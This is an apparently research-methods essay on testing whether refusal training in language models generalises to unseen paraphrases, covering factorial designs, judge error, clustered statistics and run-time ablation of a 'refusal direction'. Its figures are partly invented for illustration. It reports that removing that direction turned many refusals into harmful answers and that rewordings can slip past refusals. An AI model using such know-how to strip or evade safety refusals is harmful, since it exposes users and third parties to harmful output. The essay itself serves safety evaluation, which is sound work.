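Most doubts about these experiments come from comparisons that nobody ran, and a researcher can plan nearly all of them before training. Nobody has yet repeated for refusals the comparison Adila and colleagues made for maths and reasoning, which tested an adapter, a hidden-state edit, and both together. The edit is a small trained module that changes hidden states, and it is the only one of the three kinds of embedding transformation that a researcher can choose to train or leave out. The other two are rewording, which belongs in the test prompts, and the movement caused by fine-tuning, which the researcher measures afterwards.

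The design needs four copies of the same model. The first gets no further training. The researcher trains only the edit in the second, only the adapter in the third, and both in the fourth. The training data for these three copies has the same harmful requests with refusals and the same harmless requests with answers, in the same order. The researcher then measures how often each of the four copies refuses paraphrases that were not in the training data. The refusal rates below are invented.

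| | No adapter | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30% | 70% |
| Edit | 45% | 80% |

On its own, the edit raises refusals by 45 − 30 = 15 percentage points and the adapter raises them by 70 − 30 = 40. When the other part is already present, the edit adds 80 − 70 = 10 points and the adapter adds 80 − 45 = 35. The average effects are therefore 12.5 points for the edit and 37.5 for the adapter. The interaction is the edit's effect with the adapter minus its effect without it:

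(80 − 70) − (45 − 30) = −5 points.

Starting from the adapter gives the same answer, since 35 − 40 = −5. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses the same formula and trains every combination independently on an equal budget. The negative sign means the two parts together add less than the sum of their separate effects. It doesn't mean they work against each other, because the model with both still refuses the most.

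Many ablation studies train only the full system and versions with one part missing. Here, that would give 80% for the full system, 70% without the edit and 45% without the adapter, so the edit would seem to add 10 points and the adapter 35. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that removing one factor at a time can't separate such effects from an interaction. Separating them also requires the original model's result, 30% here, which can be measured without any training.

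A change that has an effect on its own may also lose it when combined with other changes. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, switched five design changes on and off in small language models. One of them, an extra gate on the attention output, lowered the model's loss by 0.019 when added alone but made practically no difference when averaged over 16 combinations of the five changes. Because the study tested only half of the 32 possible combinations, the gate's average effect can't be separated from a joint effect of the other four changes. A refusal study with a third factor, such as fiction in the safety data, has only eight combinations, so there is little reason to skip any.

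### How a ceiling creates an interaction

A refusal rate can't exceed 100%. If the adapter alone had reached 95%, the edit could have raised the rate by at most 5 more points, compared with the 15 it added on its own. The interaction would have been −10 points or lower even if the two parts worked in separate ways.

The same compression affects the original figures less. The odds of refusal are p/(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate. The edit alone raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.82, multiplying them by 1.91. With the adapter present, it raises them from 2.33 to 4, multiplying them by 1.71. If it had multiplied them by 1.91 again, the model with both parts would have refused 81.7% of the paraphrases rather than 80%. The shortfall is therefore 5 percentage points if the effects are expected to add, and 1.7 if they are expected to multiply the odds.

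The choice of scale depends on the question. Percentage points are better for estimating how many harmful answers a developer would prevent, but an interaction that nearly disappears on the odds scale is poor evidence that two parts share a mechanism. Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the rates. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a factor that raises an outcome in one environment and lowers it in another. The same would be true if the edit raised refusals from 30% to 45% without the adapter but lowered them from 70% to 65% with it.

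A researcher can also avoid much of the problem by choosing harder paraphrases, so that none of the four rates is close to 0% or 100%. A pilot with the adapter alone would show whether the test is too easy.

### Switching off part of a jointly trained model

Training only the model with both parts and then switching each part off would take less compute. The figures below, also invented, show how the two methods might compare.

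| Active parts | Each version trained separately | Parts switched off in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Adapter only | 70% | 55% |
| Edit only | 45% | 35% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% |

Separate training gives an interaction of −5 points, while switching parts off gives 80 − 55 − 35 + 30 = +20. This could happen if the adapters in later layers had learned to respond to the edit's correction, and so had little to respond to without it. An adapter trained alone never had that correction and had to find another way to recognise the requests.

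Both sets of figures would be right. The first shows what refusal training can achieve without each part, and the second shows what this model relies on. The error could also go the other way. If joint training had produced much the same change in both parts, either could compensate for the loss of the other, so switching off just one would have little effect.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes the same distinction. It removes parts of finished models and uses the resulting damage to judge which parts are risky to remove, not to estimate how a model trained without them would perform. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) gives an extreme example. Switching off four internal features while a model ran left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced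 it to 0%. Some of that reduction may come from the extra fine-tuning itself, so the experiment needs a control that fine-tunes the model in the same way with the features left on.

### Measuring the gain at each distance

To measure how refusals spread to prompts less similar to the training requests, a researcher should compare each test prompt's refusal rate after fine-tuning with its rate in the original model. Distant prompts may also be harder to learn from any training data, which a researcher can control for by swapping the training sets. One model trains on requests about hacking and another on requests about harassment, and both are tested on the same new prompts on both topics, so each prompt is close to one model's training data and distant from the other's.

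| Test prompts | Gain after training on hacking | Gain after training on harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 50 points | 20 points |
| Harassment | 30 points | 60 points |

Each group of test prompts is near the training data for one model and far from it for the other, so comparing the two models on the same group cancels out the difficulty of its prompts. Being near the training data adds 30 points for both the hacking and the harassment prompts. The gains of 20 and 30 points on the other topic show that refusals also spread beyond the topic used in training. If training had added 50 points to hacking prompts and 30 to harassment prompts in both models, distance would have had no effect.

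### Harmless prompts in the same style

Each prompt style in the harmful test needs matching harmless prompts. If a harmful prompt asks for a chapter in which a retired clerk writes a threatening letter, its match could ask for the same chapter with a thank-you letter. A harmful question in the past tense needs a harmless question about history. The 47-prompt experiment lacked such matches.

Over-refusal also affects how to interpret the two-by-two table. Suppose adding the edit to the adapter raises refusals of harmful paraphrases from 70% to 80% and refusals of their harmless partners from 5% to 15%. The edit may only have made the model more cautious. To check, the researcher can save several versions of each model during training and compare versions that refuse harmless requests equally often. If the model with both the adapter and the edit still refuses more harmful paraphrases than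 the model with the adapter alone, a general rise in caution can't explain the difference.

A model may also stop giving harmful answers because it can no longer write useful ones. Multiple-choice tests detect some of this damage, but it is better to check whether the model still gives full, coherent answers to the matched harmless prompts. Replies that are neither refusals nor answers should have their own category and stay in the total, because dropping them would make a model that often produces nonsense look better than it is.

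### Parameters and exposure

The model with both the adapter and the edit has more trainable parameters than the others, so it might do better for that reason alone. For example, a rank-16 adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, and a rank-8 edit made from two thin matrices has 65,536. Together they have 196,608, the same number as a rank-24 adapter on that matrix. The study therefore needs a fifth model with only the rank-24 adapter. If that model also refuses 80% of the paraphrases, the edit has added no more than extra adapter capacity would.

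Models with matched parameter counts can still differ in other ways. Sengupta matched the models at roughly 51.6 million parameters used per token, but one change brought the total to about 161.3 million because it used only some of the parameters at a time. The benefit of that change could have come from the larger total. In a refusal study, an adapter that acts on every token can do more with its parameters than an edit that acts on one, so the report of the experiment should include both the parameter counts and the token positions where each intervention acts.

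Every version should be trained on each example the same number of times. Wang and colleagues did not do this for the rank-1 and rank-2 versions of two of their models. The learning rate for every version should come from the same search, using prompts that are not in the final test.

### Variation between training runs

Two runs with different random seeds can produce different refusals from the same data. If the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, an interaction estimated from one run of each of the three trained versions has a standard error of √3 × 3, or about 5.2 points. The original model adds no run-to-run variation because it isn't fine-tuned. An interaction of −5 points would then be indistinguishable from chance. Five runs of each trained version would reduce the standard error to about 2.3 points.

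Repeating runs with different seeds can reveal small effects as well as rule them out. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread among the effects. Running every combination with a second seed showed that this estimate was about six times too large and that an improvement from extra normalisation, which had looked like noise, was real. Using the same seeds and order of examples for every version also helps, because some of the variation cancels out when the versions are compared.

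### Splitting the data by request

An "unseen paraphrase" can be a new wording of a request from the training data or a new wording of a new request. The study should report results for these separately, because a model could refuse reworded training requests by memorising the originals in a form that survives rewording, while refusing new requests requires it to recognise harm in something it has never trained on. The study should also test new requests in the style of wording used in training. If a model refuses these but not the same requests in a new style, the change in wording is causing the failure.

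For the tests on new requests, all versions of a request must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. A filter for duplicate text is not enough to ensure this, because it can miss rewordings. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, removed prompts with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more within each category of harm. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens two prompts share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. If each word is a token, "Write a letter that will frighten my neighbour into moving house" and "Could you draft something to scare the man next door into moving away?" share only "into" and "moving" out of 22 distinct words. Their similarity is 0.09, so the filter would keep both, even though they are versions of the same request.

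Foo and Lee also held out whole categories of harm, fitting their directions on some and testing them on others. A refusal study could do the same by leaving some categories out of the fine-tuning data, which would show whether refusals generalise to new kinds of harm as well as to new requests.

### Checking the paraphrases and the judge

Rewording a harmful request sometimes makes it harmless. If this happens to one in ten paraphrases, a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one will have a refusal rate of only 90%. People or a separate model should check that each paraphrase still asks for the same harmful thing as the original before anyone sees how the tested models respond. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to discard paraphrases that don't fit the result they expect.

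In one test, Foo and Lee kept a paraphrase only if a judge rated it at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the original intent and its Jaccard similarity to the original was below 0.3. The first filter removes paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the second removes those too close to the original to test generalisation. They evaluated only 47 paraphrases this way. Strict filters can also bias the test towards easy cases, because paraphrases that make their harm obvious are the most likely to pass. The study should therefore report how many paraphrases of each type it rejected.

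Errors by the judge of the replies can distort an effect even when they are equally common in every model. If the judge recognises 90% of refusals and mistakes 10% of answers for refusals, the measured rate is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

If the judge mislabels 10% of refusals and 10% of non-refusals, a true rise in the refusal rate from 30% to 70% looks like a rise from 34% to 66%, or 32 points instead of 40. Errors that differ between models are worse because they can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose the model with both the adapter and the edit often refuses with a gentle lecture, and the judge recognises only 60% of its refusals. Its true refusal rate of 80% would appear as 50%, compared with 66% for the model with the adapter alone. The edit would seem to lower refusals by 16 points when it had raised them by 10.

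To fix this, people should label a random sample of replies from every model, including replies to harmless prompts, without knowing which model wrote them. An overall accuracy figure would hide the problem in this example. The judge should also compare each reply with the original request, as in the past-tense study.

### Why 1,000 paraphrases can count as 270

A model that recognises the threat in one wording of a request for a threatening letter is more likely to recognise it in another, so ten paraphrases of the request are not ten independent tests. If the refusal rate is 70% and the correlation between paraphrases of the same request is 0.3, a model has a 55% chance of refusing both of two paraphrases, compared with 49% if they were independent.

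A standard correction from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of paraphrases per request. With ten paraphrases, this is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. A test with 100 requests and ten paraphrases of each therefore has 1,000 prompts but only as much information as 1,000/3.7, or about 270, independent ones. At a refusal rate of 70%, the standard error is not √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 1.4 points but 1.4 × √3.7, which is about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval widens from roughly ±3 points to ±5.5.

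More paraphrases of the same 100 requests would barely improve the estimate of the overall rate. Even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.5 points, because the estimate would still depend on which requests were sampled. Using 1,000 different requests with one paraphrase each would reduce the error to 1.4 points. Several paraphrases per request are still useful for finding out which kinds of wording fail.

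*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that grouping related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large as the simple formula suggested. It also warns against counting several answers to the same question as independent data. The simplest safe method is to average the results across all replies and paraphrases for each request, then calculate the standard error from the variation between requests.

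The two-by-two comparison needs more data than a single rate. If each of the four models had faced a different set of 100 requests, the standard error of the interaction would be about 5.5 points. With different requests for each model, it would take roughly 960 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of −5 points. Giving all four models the same requests reduces this number, because a request that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. For refusals, the researcher would calculate the interaction for each request and then take the average.

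Requests grouped by kind of harm form larger clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections to work well. JBB-Behaviors covers only ten kinds of harm, so it can support an estimate for new requests of those kinds, but hardly one for kinds of harm in general. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the clusters instead of the usual confidence intervals.

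### Matching prompts for a run-time ablation

Experiments on a finished model don't require retraining, but they need controls of their own. Foo and Lee's study, for example, includes several. They examined five models that take spoken requests, each made by attaching a speech component to an existing text model. They removed a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests, then measured the change in refusal margin, which is the model's preference for starting its reply with words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure".

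Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one that matches it in topic, sentence form and length, so that harm is the main difference. Foo and Lee first matched their pairs by topic, so that the direction wouldn't merely separate one topic from another. For example, they paired a request to write malicious software with one about how security staff contain it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at one middle layer lowered the margin by 7.10. But the pairs differed in form, because the harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones were natural commands. When Foo and Lee recalculated the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect shrank to 1.79. The new prompts also had different topics, so the two results don't show exactly how much of the first effect came from form.

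A second control removes other directions in the same way. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 in the main test, but this is a weak comparison. When hidden states have 3,584 numbers, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/3,584 of a hidden state's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Foo and Lee therefore also removed structure-matched directions, calculated from the difference between two groups of harmless prompts. This changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by at most 1.89 across eight attempts. The original effect of 7.10 is far larger. The effect of 1.79 is well above the average for the matched controls but slightly below their maximum, so it is much weaker evidence of an effect specific to refusal.

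### When the information survives

Removing a direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the hidden state. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a model that stores a value y twice, as (y, y). Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, y). A classifier that read the first number then fails, but a new one can read y from the second.

Jiang tested this on small models that tracked quantities such as the depth of nested brackets. After removing the direction that a classifier used, Jiang trained a new classifier on what was left, and it recovered nearly the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. The model's performance after this removal therefore couldn't show whether it needed the information, whether or not performance dropped sharply. When Jiang kept removing directions until no simple classifier worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative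 accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

If removing a harm direction leaves a model's refusals unchanged, the researcher should train a new classifier to detect harm from the altered hidden states before concluding that the model doesn't use information about harm. Even if the classifier fails, some doubt remains, because it might miss information stored in a more complex form.

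### What to put in place of the missing component

The usual projection sets the component along a direction to zero, as if zero meant "no refusal". In the earlier three-number example, however, the average harmless prompt had a component of 2 and the average harmful prompt had one of 7. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, put the harmless average in place of zero:

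h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂ + (h₋·r̂)r̂,

where h₋ is the average hidden state for harmless prompts. For the prompt at (4, 7, 1), setting the component to zero gave (−0.8, 0.6, 1). Adding back 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (0.4, 2.2, 1), whose component along r̂ is 2, the same as a typical harmless prompt's.

In one of their ten models, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, setting the component to zero made the model output strings of meaningless characters, while setting it to the harmless average kept the text coherent. Zero had worked in the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested, but a researcher can't know in advance whether it will work in another model.

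*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such replacements on one scale. In this example, a dose of +1 sets the component to the harmful average of 7, −1 sets it to the harmless average of 2, and 0 sets it to the midpoint of 4.5. Setting the component to zero is then a dose of −1.8, well beyond the value for a normal harmless prompt. Two studies that both "remove" a direction may therefore apply different doses, and so may one study in two models. Testing several values between the harmful and harmless averages would show whether refusals fall steadily or only after the intervention leaves the normal range.

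### Compensation by other components

Other parts of a model can compensate for a removed part and hide the effect of removing it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. Removing the three main attention heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with their backups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding up the effects of removing each head alone. A random set of the same size showed no such excess. This is the same kind of interaction as in the two-by-two design, but between attention heads rather than trained parts, and detecting it requires removing the heads together.

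Compensation after an ablation can come from components opposing the main signal less, rather than from a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues studied models that judged statements true or false and found components that opposed the main signal before any intervention. Weakening that signal also weakened the opposition, which looked like a repair. Of the 81 components they tested, 52 behaved this way, although they had chosen the components for their links to words about truth. If refusals partly survive the removal of a direction, measuring the other components before and after would help to show whether they have taken over its role or only stopped opposing it.

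### Interventions that break the model

A large effect may only mean that the ablation broke the model. Borobia and colleagues removed all 18 layers of one type from a 24-layer model, and its average score on five tests fell to 0.202. Removing 18 random layers gave 0.199. Both versions were too damaged for the scores to show what that type of layer does. The equivalent mistake in a refusal experiment would be to count a model as compliant because it no longer refuses, when it can't write a sentence.

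Each intervention needs a test on harmless prompts, a measure of ordinary text prediction, and people or a good judge to read full replies. Foo and Lee's results show why checking only the first word of a reply is not enough. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal margin by similar amounts in four models, between 5.56 and 7.69. It turned 75% of one model's refusals into harmful answers, but only 49%, 10% and 0% of the refusals in the other three.

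A further check is to put the missing component back. Foo and Lee did this using one number recorded for each prompt, and it restored 95% of the lost margin, while a random direction restored none. For a failed paraphrase, the corresponding test would be to add the missing harm signal from the plain request and check whether the refusal returns. Adding the same amount of a structure-matched signal should leave the answer unchanged.

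The evidence a study needs depends on which claim it makes.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Refusals spread to new paraphrases | A gain over the original model on new requests in new wordings, without a similar rise for harmless prompts in the same style |
| Refusals spread mainly near the training data | Larger gains for nearby prompts when two models swap training topics |
| An edit adds something that an adapter can't | Separately trained versions, repeated runs, and a larger adapter that does worse than the pair |
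| Refusal training needs a component | Retraining without it, with equal data and a fair search for settings |
| A finished model relies on a component | Run-time removal that beats matched controls and leaves harmless answers intact |
| A paraphrase works by weakening the harm signal | A weaker signal in the paraphrase, and a refusal that returns when only that signal does |
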